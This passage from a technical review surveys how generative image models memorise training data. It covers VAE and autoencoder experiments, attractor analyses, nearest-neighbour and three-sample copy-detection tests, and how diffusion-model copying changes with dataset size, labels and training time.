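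The same pattern appeared within each split. Bozkurt and colleagues sorted the test images into four equal groups by distance to the nearest training image. In the most distant group, the outputs of one-layer networks were closer to the true image than to the theoretical weighted average on every split the researchers compared. But the outputs of three-layer networks on the checkerboard were closer to the weighted average.

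These results qualify the finding about depth, because extra layers improved reconstruction when training images were close by but worsened it when they were far away. The 2018 test with the nines is one of the harder cases because it removed a whole class of nearby training images.

### A weaker penalty and less memorisation

Let D be a VAE's reconstruction loss, also known as the distortion, and R the penalty on its encoder, known as the rate. Training minimises

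D + βR

where β sets the strength of the penalty and is 1 in a standard VAE. Researchers often regard the rate as a safeguard against overfitting, because it limits how precisely a code can identify an image. This view also fits the argument by Shu and colleagues that a smoother encoder reduces overfitting in the decoder.

Bozkurt and colleagues trained networks with twelve values of β, from 0.001 to 5, and found the opposite for deep networks. On the sparse split, three-layer VAEs produced outputs resembling stored pieces when β was large, and showed no apparent memorisation when it was small. The average log-probability on held-out images was highest at β = 0.1, where three-layer networks nearly matched one-layer ones. The weaker penalty therefore improved both the model's reconstructions and its generalisation, as measured on held-out images.

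One-layer networks on sparse data behaved more conventionally. Their error on unseen pieces fell as the penalty weight β decreased, then rose somewhat when β became very small. Stopping training early removed this rise, which suggests it was ordinary overfitting.

To explain the result for deep networks, Bozkurt and colleagues split the rate into two parts:

R = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first part, the mutual information, measures how much information a code z contains about which training image x it came from. The second part, a divergence, measures how far the combined distribution of codes for all training images is from the standard Gaussian p(z).

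As β fell below 1, the mutual information levelled off at its maximum, the logarithm of the number of training images (about 9.7 nats for 16,384 images). Weakening the penalty further could not make the codes more informative, but it did let their overall distribution move away from a Gaussian. Bozkurt and colleagues concluded that the pressure towards a Gaussian was what harmed generalisation. To test this, they trained VAEs with one part of the penalty at a time. Penalising only the departure from the Gaussian gave almost the same results as the full penalty, while penalising only the mutual information gave very different ones.

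They argue that the Gaussian shape is harmful because it forces different kinds of image into one continuous cloud of codes. The decoder then has to change its output abruptly where, for example, the region for one class borders the region for another. In support, they found that the decoder's weights grew larger as β increased, so a stronger penalty made the decoder more complex. The argument about classes fits MNIST better than the tetrominoes, which all have the same shape and vary continuously, so it may not fully explain the effect in the dataset that revealed it.

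The levelling-off is another reason not to treat weight perplexity as a measure of copying. Before one sees a code, all N training images are equally likely to be its source, so the entropy is log N. After one sees it, the entropy is that of the weights. The mutual information is the average difference between the two, so when it reaches log N, the average entropy of the weights is zero and their perplexity is 1. An unlimited decoder would then be a pure lookup on the training codes, but the trained three-layer networks showed the least memorisation in this range of β.

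Three-layer convolutional networks also improved as β fell, with broadly similar results on MNIST, small pictures of clothing and photographs of toys. The main exception was 3dShapes, a dataset of rendered rooms containing coloured objects, where these networks did best at an intermediate β.

### Retrieval by design

If a standard Gaussian is a poor distribution for the codes, the distribution can be built from the training images instead. *Exemplar VAE* does this, and makes retrieval an explicit part of the model. To generate an image, it picks a stored image at random, draws a new code from a Gaussian centred on that image's code, and decodes it. The codes then follow a mixture of N Gaussians, one for each stored image.

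Trained without modification, this model overfits severely, because it can account for each training image by retrieving that same image. Leaving each image out of the stored set while the model learns to account for it forces the model to learn how one image can turn into a different one. On MNIST, this raised the average log-probability of held-out digits from −101.33 to −82.35 nats. Using a random half of the other stored images at each step raised it slightly further, to −82.09. An ordinary VAE with a comparable network scored −84.45.

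Retrieval does not by itself prevent a model from generalising, at least as measured by held-out log-probability. The Exemplar VAE did somewhat better than a VAE with no stored images when it used the leave-one-out step, and far worse without it. Its samples keep the content of the retrieved image and vary its style, more visibly for clothing and handwritten characters than for digits. We cannot tell from the held-out scores how it would handle a class missing from its training data, such as the nines.

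### Autoencoders without noise or penalty

An ordinary autoencoder learns only to reconstruct its input, with no noise added to its codes and no penalty on them. With few training examples and a very large network, it can store almost the whole training set. On their own, the tetromino results might suggest that ordinary autoencoders copy the least, because a VAE becomes similar to one as β approaches zero.

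Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, detected memorisation by repeatedly feeding an autoencoder's output back in as its next input. If the autoencoder f reconstructs a training image x perfectly, then f(x) = x, and repeated passes leave the image unchanged. A slightly different image x + δ becomes approximately x + Jδ after one pass and x + Jᵏδ after k passes, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. If every eigenvalue of J is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the difference shrinks to zero and the output converges to x. A training image that draws in nearby images in this way is called an attractor.

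A seven-layer autoencoder trained on 100 MNIST digits almost always turned unseen digits into training digits after enough passes through the network. A 14-layer autoencoder trained on 20 digits needed only one pass.

In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained a ten-layer network on 500 small ImageNet photographs until its reconstruction error was below 10⁻⁸, then confirmed from the eigenvalues that all 500 were attractors. Starting from 40,000 other photographs and 20,000 random-noise images, they found no end point except the training photographs.

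They also counted how many of 100 MNIST digits became attractors in fully connected networks of different sizes.

| Hidden layers | 128 neurons per layer | 256 neurons per layer | 512 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 16 | 22 | 38 | 49 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

As in the VAE experiments, depth mattered more than width. Attractors became common only in networks much deeper than the three-layer VAEs. However, the experiment with the nines used a different measure, the decoder's output after a single pass, while an attractor may become visible only after many passes.

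When Radhakrishnan and colleagues started from corrupted versions of the 500 stored photographs, the network recovered the originals about as often as a nearest-neighbour program, which picks the closest training photograph. They conjecture that large fully connected networks divide the space of images in nearly the same way as such a program. In a two-dimensional example, however, the regions that led to each training point looked quite different from those of a nearest-neighbour rule.

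A network can fit its training images perfectly without making them attractors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that a simple network has infinitely many settings that reproduce a training example without making it an attractor, so the attractors come from an inductive bias of the training procedure. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (Jiang and Pehlevan, 2020) derives conditions under which training examples become attractors in the limit of infinitely wide networks, and finds that several examples can become attractors together if the input vectors are long enough.

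*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) analyses a two-layer autoencoder that learns to remove noise. When the network was trained on five photographs of faces, the columns of its weight matrix contained those photographs. When it was trained on 10,000, it captured general statistics of the faces instead.

### Why good reconstructions can hide stored images

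Attractors show that reconstruction is an imperfect test of generalisation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2018) prove that, for any finite training set, there is a two-layer autoencoder that reconstructs new data with an arbitrarily small average error and still has every training example as an attractor. In one dimension, such a function could follow f(x) = x except for a tiny flat step at each training point. It leaves nearly every input unchanged, but moves an input close to a training point onto that point.

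Trained networks can behave similarly. One that stored 2,000 MNIST digits could leave a test digit almost unchanged after a single pass, but repeated passes turned it into a training digit. The shallow VAE's passable nines are therefore good evidence that its decoder does more than return stored digits, but it may still have stored some.

Conversely, a network can reconstruct images well without having learned anything about the data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that a function that returns its input unchanged has zero error on any test image and requires no training. A VAE with 50-number codes cannot do this for all possible images of 784 pixels, but it could learn a general way of compressing pen strokes that works for nines too. It would then generalise in the sense of handling a missing class, without the decoder representing how common nines are or which codes should produce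 them.

### From small networks to current models

With small networks, researchers can calculate the theoretical weighted average for every output and change one factor at a time over thousands of training runs. Experiments on these networks show that ordinary training can bring a decoder close to a lookup, and that three hidden layers are enough when the training data are sparse. They do not show how often current image generators do the same, partly because those generators have different architectures.

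In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to return their input unchanged and showed how much architecture matters. After training on 60,000 digits, fully connected networks with one and ten layers reproduced new digits well but failed on other kinds of image. A convolutional network with 20 layers reproduced those other images reasonably well too.

The contrast was even greater with a single training digit. Convolutional networks with up to about five layers learned to return almost any image accurately, whereas one with 20 layers returned the training digit whatever the input. Fully connected networks did not learn to return new images, and shallow ones did not consistently return the training digit either. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so one image gives it many examples of how an input patch should relate to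 an output patch. A fully connected network has to learn each position separately. Some of the copying in small fully connected networks may therefore come from their lack of this built-in structure, which image generators based on convolutional networks have.

A larger training set does not necessarily put a model in the easy case either. Tetrominoes vary in only five ways, so 82,000 of them cover the possibilities fairly densely. Bozkurt and colleagues expect that in most real datasets, test images differ substantially from their nearest training images, as they do in the paper's harder splits. They caution that their architectures were far from the state of the art even in 2021, and that they did not vary the length of the code or the shape of the prior.

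Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, applied the attractor method to larger networks. They first trained 30 convolutional autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. Those with the shortest codes, up to 16 numbers, had the attractors that most resembled training images and were the worst at reconstructing test images. They attribute this to too much constraint on the network rather than too much capacity. This resembles the result for the VAEs that memorised more under a stronger penalty, but a short code limits how much information can pass through, and such a limit did not drive the VAE result.

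They then examined the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose denoiser works on compressed codes instead of pixels. Starting from 4,096 random codes, they repeatedly applied the decoder and then the encoder until the codes settled. Combinations of the resulting attractors reconstructed photographs, satellite images and medical images more accurately than combinations of random codes did. The attractors therefore contain structure that is useful across many kinds of image, which would be surprising if they were only stored pictures. But the test measures only how useful the attractors are for reconstruction, so some of them could still be close to particular training images.

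## Tests that compare generated samples with the training set

Researchers can test for copying by generating samples and looking for close matches in the training set. This works for every family of generative model, unlike feeding images back through a network, which requires a model that takes images as input. However, the researcher has to decide how close a match must be to count as a copy.

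### Distance and its baseline

The simplest measure is the distance from a generated sample to its nearest training example. For images, this is often the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. The distance is hard to interpret on its own because it depends partly on what the image shows. A picture of a clear sky is close to many other pictures, but a crowd scene is far from almost all of them. Nearest neighbours also get closer by chance as the training set grows.

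Held-out images provide a baseline because the model cannot have copied them. If generated images are typically closer to the training set than held-out images are, the difference needs an explanation. Majhi and Bagchi (2026) complain in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that most audits skip this comparison and instead check a similarity score against a fixed threshold, without estimating how often a model that had memorised nothing would exceed it.

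With text-to-image models, the baseline must also account for the prompt. A caption describes its image, so pictures generated from the caption will resemble that image even if the model has not memorised it. When Majhi and Bagchi ranked images against random ones, they wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 control images as memorised. They then compared each candidate with control images that had gone through the same process, and identified 36 of 61 images known to be memorised, at an expected false-discovery rate of 5%.

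### The ratio test

A common rule for diffusion models uses a second training example as the yardstick. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, took it from earlier work by Yoon and colleagues. If d₁ is the distance from a sample to its nearest training example and d₂ the distance to the second nearest, the sample counts as memorised when

d₁/d₂ < 1/3

The memorisation rate is the share of samples that meet this condition. The figure of one third has no theoretical basis; Gu and colleagues kept it because it matched people's judgements of what looks copied. Dodson and colleagues used the same rule to count copies.

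| Case | d₁ | d₂ | d₁/d₂ | Memorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sample close to one training image | 2 | 9 | 0.22 | Yes |
| The same sample, with an exact duplicate of that image in the training set | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | No |
| The same sample, with a near duplicate instead | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | No |
| A sample further from its nearest image | 5 | 9 | 0.56 | No |

The sample in the second row is the same as in the first, but the duplicate is now its second-nearest neighbour. (For a perfect copy of a duplicated image, the ratio is zero divided by zero.) Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, point out that duplicates make the criterion meaningless and that CIFAR-10 contains some. This weakness is serious because models are especially likely to reproduce images that occur more than once in their training data.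 One variant divides by the average distance to several neighbours instead. If a sample has 50 neighbours, two at distance 2 and the rest at distance 9, the average is 8.72 and the ratio is 0.23, so the test can still detect the copy when there is a single duplicate.

The rule has the opposite problem with isolated images. If two training images are a distance D apart, a sample can be as far as D/2 from one of them and still be on the borderline of counting as its copy. When D is large, the sample may resemble that image only loosely.

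Published rates are not always comparable, because Gegenfurtner and colleagues define the test with squared distances. A threshold of one third on squared distances corresponds to about 0.58 on ordinary distances, so the sample in the last row would count as memorised by that measure.

A memorisation rate also doesn't show how many distinct training examples a model copies, as *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) notes. Majhi and Bagchi trained a diffusion model on 200 CIFAR-10 images and drew 500 samples. By their own criterion, a sample was a copy if its distance from a training image was less than a quarter of the typical spacing between real images. They found 401 copies, but of only 128 different images.

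### The three-sample test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, built the held-out baseline into a test of the whole model. It has four steps:

1. Collect the training set, n held-out examples and m generated samples.
2. Measure the distance from each held-out example and each generated sample to its nearest training example.
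3. Compare every generated sample with every held-out example, and let U be the number of pairs in which the generated sample is further from the training set. If the model matches the underlying distribution, U should be about half of all mn pairs.
4. Convert U to a standard score, Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12). A strongly negative score indicates copying, and a strongly positive one indicates underfitting.

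Suppose the held-out samples lie at distances 4, 6 and 9 from the training set, and the generated ones at 2, 3 and 5. The generated sample is further away in only one of the nine pairs (5 against 4), so the generated samples are suspiciously close. A real test needs more than 20 samples of each kind for the standard score, Z, to be reliable. Z also depends on the number of samples. If the generated sample is further away in 40% of pairs, Z is about −2.4 with 100 samples of each kind and −7.7 with 1,000, although the closeness is the same.

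A model can copy in one region and produce poor samples in another, and the two effects can cancel out in an overall score. Meehan and colleagues therefore divided the data into clusters, computed Z in each, and averaged the scores, weighted by each cluster's share of the held-out data. In one VAE trained on MNIST, one cluster scored −8.54 and another scored +3.30. As they widened a three-layer VAE, the average fell below zero. They also tested BigGAN, a large image GAN, on three ImageNet classes. The average stayed below zero until they set the generator to nearly its maximum variety. With only 50 held-out images per class, they could use no more than three clusters.

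Copying may also occur in regions that don't match any cluster. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) therefore counts a generated sample as a copy of a training example if some ball around the example contains the sample, has very little probability under the true distribution, and has at least λ times as much under the model. If λ is 10, a ball containing one in 100,000 real images would have to contain at least one in 10,000 generated ones. Estimating such small probabilities takes a great many samples.

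Majhi and Bagchi object to how people interpret the three-sample test. If a generator produces only typical examples, its samples will be closer to the training set than held-out data are, even if it has never had access to the training set. They demonstrated this with data from a ten-dimensional Gaussian and a generator that sampled from a Gaussian with 0.7 times the spread. This generator scored −9.8, while one that copied a fifth of its samples from the training set scored only −3.7. The same effect may at least partly explain the BigGAN result, because reducing a GAN's variety also concentrates its samples on typical images.

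Their alternative is to pool the training and held-out images, relabel them at random many times, and recompute the statistic each time. If the generated samples resemble the training images no more than the held-out ones, the statistic for the true labels should be typical of those for the random labels. The narrow generator passed this test (p = 0.91) and the copying one failed (p = 0.0005).

Majhi and Bagchi then tried several statistics on 24 small generators that reproduced almost none of their training images. The original three-sample score, interpreted in the usual way, flagged ten of them. With random relabelling, the share of samples whose nearest real image was a training image still flagged seven, but a count restricted to near duplicates flagged none. They do not regard those seven as mistakes, because the models did favour their training images slightly, though not by copying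 them.

### Scoring copying and quality together

The most widely used quality score for image generators, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the means and covariances of features that a recognition network extracts from real and generated images. It does not penalise copying. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, found that a program that only returns training images gets a better FID on CIFAR-10 test images than the best models of the time.

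One score accounts for quality, variety and novelty. To compute it, researchers convert all images to features, place a Gaussian on each generated image, and adjust each Gaussian's width separately to give the training images the highest possible probability. They then measure how much probability the combined Gaussians give to held-out images.

Copies lower the score because of the width adjustment. When a generated image lies almost on top of a training image, a very narrow Gaussian fits best, because narrowing a Gaussian raises the density at its centre. In one dimension, that density is about 0.4 for a width of 1 and about 40 for a width of 0.01. But with a width of 0.01, a held-out image one unit away gets a density proportional to e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, practically zero. Blurry images and missing variety also lower the score, because they leave held-out images far from every Gaussian. The score does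 not distinguish between these three faults, but unusually narrow Gaussians identify the likely copies.

### How many different images a GAN can make

A generator can lack variety without copying anything. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated variety using the birthday paradox, the fact that among only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, the probability of a repeat among s samples is about

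1 − exp(−s²/2N)

If a model can produce N equally likely samples, the chance that a batch of s samples contains a duplicate reaches 50% when N is about 0.72s², which Arora and Zhang round to s². They drew several batches, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each, and checked those pairs by eye for near duplicates.

For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN trained on the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, about 400 samples were enough for a 50% chance of a duplicate. This suggests that it could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so in the training set. ALI, another design, needed about 1,000 samples, which suggests about a million faces. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the number of samples needed ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for aeroplanes and ships, which suggests between 2,500 and 250,000 distinct images, depending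 on the class.

These figures describe the images that a generator produces most of the time. A generator that returned one picture 10% of the time would probably repeat it within 20 samples, however varied the rest of its output was. The test also needs sharp images. Arora and Zhang could not apply it properly to VAEs because the faces they generated were too blurry for a person to tell whether two were the same.

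The duplicated images did not look like their nearest training images, so these GANs were repeatedly generating the same new images. The number of distinct outputs is therefore poor evidence for or against copying. A lookup table of a million photographs would return only copies, but its output would seem more varied than DCGAN's.

In theory, a discriminator of unlimited capacity forces a GAN to match its training set. Arora and Zhang cite an earlier proof that a generator can succeed against a limited discriminator by producing only a fairly small set of images, which need not include any training images. In a rough experiment, they found that the variety of generated images grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. Trained GANs can therefore fall short of the theoretical optimum by producing too little variety, which is a different fault from nearest-neighbour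 matching.

### Pixels and learned features

Arora and Zhang used pixel distance for the CelebA faces, which are centred and aligned, but found it uninformative for CIFAR-10. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values, so a shifted copy may be further from the original than an unrelated picture with a similar background. Pixel distance can therefore miss copies and match images that only share large plain areas.

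Many researchers instead compare features from a network called SSCD, trained to recognise copies after cropping, recolouring and other edits. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (2024) uses pixel distance for near-exact copies and SSCD for copied objects within a new picture.

Feature similarity also produces false positives. In building an image dataset, *MONET* (2026) found that SSCD gave two quotation posters with the same portrait but different words a similarity of 0.91, well above a common threshold for copying of 0.6. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) needed a threshold of 0.85 because all pictures of early embryos look alike.

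Features can also discard the information that identifies an image's subject, which matters most for privacy. *LCMem* (2025) measured how well different methods distinguish matching pairs of images from non-matching ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SSCD scored 0.996 at recognising copies, but only 0.749 at recognising two images of the same subject. A pixel-based measure scored 0.956 and 0.698 on the same two tasks.

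Which training image is "nearest" depends on the measure. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) compared five detectors on the same candidates. One favoured images with similar colour and texture, another those with similar corners and rigid shapes, and a third those with similar brightness and contrast, so their best matches were different training images.

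### The dimension of the learned manifold

Some copying is hard to detect with any distance measure. Stable Diffusion can reproduce the layout of a training image but change its colours and textures, so the result is far from the original in pixel distance. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) describes such cases by how many independent ways an image can vary and still be one the model could generate.

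Realistic images are a small part of the space of all possible pixel combinations, and they form a surface called a manifold. Its dimension at a given image is the number of independent ways the image can change and still be realistic. Ross and colleagues compare this true dimension with that of the manifold the model has learned. If the learned dimension at a training image is zero, the model can produce an exact copy of that image but no slight variations of it. If the dimension is low but not zero, some features can vary while others, such as the layout, stay fixed.

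When the learned dimension is lower than the true one, the model has overfitted. But both can be low. If a dataset contains many copies of one picture, even a perfect model of that dataset will reproduce it. Both can also be low when a prompt names a famous artwork, such as *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, because few different images fit the prompt. Ross and colleagues call this data-driven memorisation and argue that better generalisation cannot prevent it. The excess-probability definition doesn't count it as copying, because the model gives the picture no more probability than the data do, but it would probably still worry a company that wants to avoid reproducing a protected image.

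One can estimate the dimension of the manifold a diffusion model has learned by adding slight noise to an image many times and recording the direction of the denoiser's correction each time. The corrections point back to the manifold at right angles, so subtracting the number of dimensions they span from the dimension of the full space gives the manifold's dimension. For a line in three-dimensional space, the corrections would span two dimensions, leaving one for the line.

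Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 images from each of two models trained on CIFAR-10, a diffusion model and a GAN, and labelled likely copies by hand. The estimated dimension was generally lower for copies than for other images. The exact copies matched training images in low-dimensional surroundings, so they seemed to be data-driven. The GAN's partial copies matched more ordinary training images, which suggests overfitting.

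Ross and colleagues also compared 86 images that Stable Diffusion was known to have memorised with 4,251 others, and again found lower dimensions for the memorised ones. This method needs neither a search of the training set nor the image's caption. However, simple pictures also have low dimension, so the two groups overlap. They couldn't estimate the true dimension for images this large, so they couldn't separate overfitting from data-driven memorisation in this experiment.

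### Bias towards the training set without copies

A model's samples can be biased towards its training data even when none is a recognisable copy. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on different sets of 1,024 small greyscale faces and generated samples from the same starting noise, much as Kadkhodaie and colleagues had done. Early in training, the models' outputs became more alike. Then, while the error on held-out images was still falling, the outputs began to diverge, and some took on features of the nearest faces in their own model's training set. By the ratio test, the average memorisation rate stayed below 0.1% throughout.

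This matters for developers who stop training when the held-out error is lowest, because by then the samples from the models in this experiment had been getting closer to the training images for some time.

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call a systematic difference in how a model treats training and unseen data structural memorisation. They added the same amount of noise to training and validation images and compared how accurately a diffusion model restored them:

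gap = (validation error − training error) / training error

If the errors are 0.12 and 0.10, the gap is 0.2. In models trained on ImageNet and CIFAR, the gap grew with longer training and larger networks, and was widest at intermediate noise levels. Dodson and colleagues had found that copying depended mainly on these intermediate levels.

This gap concerns noisy versions of real images, so Kaiser and Kollmann also examined the model's estimates while it was generating new images. They measured each estimate's average feature similarity to its 20 nearest training images and subtracted the same average for validation images. The estimates were more similar to the training images, and the difference grew as training continued. Similarity to the validation images did not fall, so comparing the estimates only with unseen data would not have revealed a problem. Kaiser and Kollmann caution that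 the size of this effect may depend on the feature network and the choice of reference images. They leave open how it relates to copying in finished samples.

### Resemblance and cause

A close match shows that an output resembles a training image, but not that the image caused the output. In the experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, two models trained on sets with no photographs in common produced nearly the same face. If one set had contained a similar face, a nearest-neighbour search would have made it look like the source of that model's output, even though the other model produced nearly the same face without it. Similarity searches can therefore identify the wrong training image as the source, as experiments that remove training data confirm.

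Random relabelling comes closer to showing a cause. If images are assigned at random to the training set or the held-out set, any greater resemblance between the model's outputs and the training images must come from training on them. This shows that the model depends on its training set as a whole, but it does not link a particular output to a particular image.

van den Burg and Williams make a similar distinction for individual examples. A nearest-neighbour test measures how close the model's samples come to a training example. Their own leave-one-out score measures how much the probability that the model gives to the example depends on having trained on it.

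## Diffusion models trained on growing amounts of data

The empirical optimal denoiser is the function that minimises a diffusion model's training loss. It always copies the training data, but it becomes harder for a network to fit as the training set grows. If trained models copy because they approximate this denoiser, adding images should reduce copying, and larger networks or longer training should increase it. Several groups have tested this by changing one condition at a time and counting the copies, usually with the ratio test.

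### The largest training set a model mostly copies

Gu and colleagues trained EDM, a widely used image diffusion model, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found no copies among 10,000 samples at any point in training. With 20,000 or 10,000 images, the share of copies stayed close to zero, but with 5,000 or 2,000 it became noticeable. They then trained for 40,000 passes over the data, ten times as long as before. Over 90% of the samples from a model trained on 1,000 images were now copies, while a model trained on 5,000 still did not reproduce a large share of its training set.

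To compare conditions, "On Memorization in Diffusion Models" defines effective model memorisation as the size of the largest training set for which at least 90% of a model's samples are copies. The 90% threshold is a convention, and the measure depends on the images, the network and the training procedure. It was about 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 at full resolution, and higher when the images were shrunk.

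| Image size | Numbers per image | Largest set mostly copied | Numbers in that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 1,000 | 3.1 million |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | just over 4,000 | just over 3.1 million |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | about 8,000 | 1.5 million |

All three rows used the same network, and small images are easier to store. This can explain why the larger images were not copied more, even though the exact optimum behaves more like a lookup in higher dimensions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues instead enlarged their network along with the images, from 360,000 parameters at 20 by 20 pixels to 31 million at 160 by 160. In their experiments, larger images needed more training data before the error on training and test images became similar, but the extra amount needed was much smaller from 80 to 160 pixels than from 40 to 80.

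Wider networks copied larger training sets. When Gu and colleagues increased the width by a factor of 2.5, to about 219 million parameters, the threshold rose from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Extra depth raised the threshold only up to a point, and their deepest network, with 138 million parameters, mostly copied sets of only 1,000 to 2,000 images. Depth had mattered more than width in the small autoencoders, so neither result is a general rule about network shape.

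Some design choices that have little to do with size also greatly affected the share of copies. Two standard versions of the U-Net were trained on the same 1,000 images, and one produced over 90% copies while the other produced about 45%. Weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, had almost no effect at low settings but drastically reduced copying at higher ones. For a model trained on 2,000 images, the share of copies was 61% without weight decay, 36% at a setting of 0.01 and 0.03% at 0.05. Making the images more varied, by adding classes or more breeds of dog, lowered the threshold only slightly.

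### Labels that make copying easier

Many diffusion models receive a label, such as "frog" or "ship", along with the noisy image and learn to produce images that fit the label. Gu and colleagues found that models trained with CIFAR-10's ten class labels copied more than models trained without labels. They suspected that the labels gave the network useful information about the images, so they replaced them with ten labels assigned at random. Models trained with the random labels copied about as much as those trained with the real ones.

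The amount of copying depended on the number of labels. With 5,000 training images, about 10% of samples were copies when all the images shared one label, and over 90% were copies when the images had 1,000 random labels. In the most extreme version, each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images had its own label. Within 12,000 passes over the data, more than 65% of that model's samples were copies, while the same kind of model without labels still produced none.

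The formula for the optimum explains why meaningless labels have this effect. Given a label, the best denoiser averages only over the training images with that label. If 1,000 labels are spread over 5,000 images, each average includes about five images. If every image has its own label, the best denoiser returns that label's image whatever the noise looks like, so the network no longer has to identify an image from noise.

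So a lack of room to store the images probably doesn't explain why the unlabelled model produced no copies. The comparison isn't exact, because a labelled network has an extra layer for processing labels, and 50,000 labels make that layer large. It also provides little evidence about how an unlabelled model would behave if trained for longer.

In a related experiment with meaningful labels, Kaiser and Kollmann grouped CIFAR-10 images by visual similarity into varying numbers of classes and retrained EDM each time. As the classes became finer, the gap between the model's error on training and unseen images widened and moved to higher noise levels. They regard text-to-image models as the extreme case, since a detailed caption may describe only one training image.

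Gu and colleagues tested the effect of captions by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on small sets of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. They gave every image either the caption "a picture" or one that named its class.

| Training images | Copies with the same caption for all | Copies with the class in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22.0% | 46.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 10.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.2% |

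These figures are for updating the whole denoiser. Another method takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Its smallest version produced no copies, even with 400 images. Stable Diffusion had already trained on billions of images, but it still copied a few hundred new ones.

### Copying starts later on larger training sets

A model that copies at the end of training may have produced good new images for a period earlier in training. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when this period begins and ends. They trained U-Nets with about 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels, and regularly checked the samples for quality and copies.

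Sample quality, measured by FID, peaked after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 photographs, the samples are therefore good and not copied between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000 photographs, this period lasts until about 3 million steps. By the same arithmetic, copying starts before quality peaks if there are fewer than about 330 photographs.

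A larger training set increases the number of times a model can see each image before it starts copying. Repetition alone could have explained the results with batches of 512 photographs. At 300 steps per image, the network had seen each photograph about 150,000 times when copying began, regardless of how many photographs there were. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore also trained with the entire training set in every step, so that after a given number of steps every model had seen each of its images equally often. Models with larger training sets still started copying later, in proportion to the size of the set.

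They explain the delay by the shape of the function that the network has to fit. At low noise, the empirical optimal denoiser has a smooth part, which is close to the ideal denoiser for the underlying distribution, and a jagged part that depends on the particular training images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. Bonnaire and colleagues worked this out for a simplified network with one trainable layer and Gaussian data, where training follows a linear equation. The solution splits into independent components, and a component with rate λ closes its remaining error in proportion to

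exp(−λτ)

after training time τ, so it takes a time of about 1/λ to learn. The rates fall into two separate groups. The high rates belong to the smooth part and don't depend on the number of examples. The low rates belong to the example-specific part, and when the network has far more parameters than there are examples, the time they require grows in proportion to the number of examples.

Doubling the network's width halved the training time needed to reach both good samples and the first copies, so the smallest training set that allowed a period of good samples without copying stayed about the same size. This held for networks of 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, a narrow range compared with current image generators. The step counts will not transfer to other set-ups. On synthetic data, Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, produced the same two stages in far fewer steps.

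Stopping early therefore protects against recognisable copies. It may not remove every trace of individual training images, because Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that samples can start drifting towards the nearest training faces while the held-out error is still falling. Bonnaire and colleagues expect early stopping to be unnecessary once the training set exceeds a size that depends on the network's architecture, because the network then can't represent the jagged part at all and won't copy however long it trains.

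### Overfitting without copying

In the experiments with faces, the loss on held-out images began to rise some time before the first copies appeared. In principle this delay can be very long, as it is in the wide networks that Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analysed in the lazy regime, where parameters hardly move during training. These networks fit the training loss with narrow bumps that the sampler never reaches.

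For a training time proportional to the number of dimensions d, such a network learns how the coordinates of the data vary together, starting with the directions of greatest variance. Its error on new data is lowest during this stage. The bumps bring the training loss close to zero after a time proportional to a somewhat higher power of d, and by then the network has lost what it learned. It approaches the empirical optimal denoiser and returns training examples only after a time longer than any fixed power of d. Its excess error on new data then doubles.

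Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues therefore distinguish between fitting the training loss too closely, reproducing the training examples, and failing to match the underlying distribution. In their model, overfitting the loss and failing to match the distribution happen at almost the same time, and copying comes much later. A near-zero training loss would be good evidence that the samples don't match the underlying distribution, but it wouldn't reliably show that they are copies.

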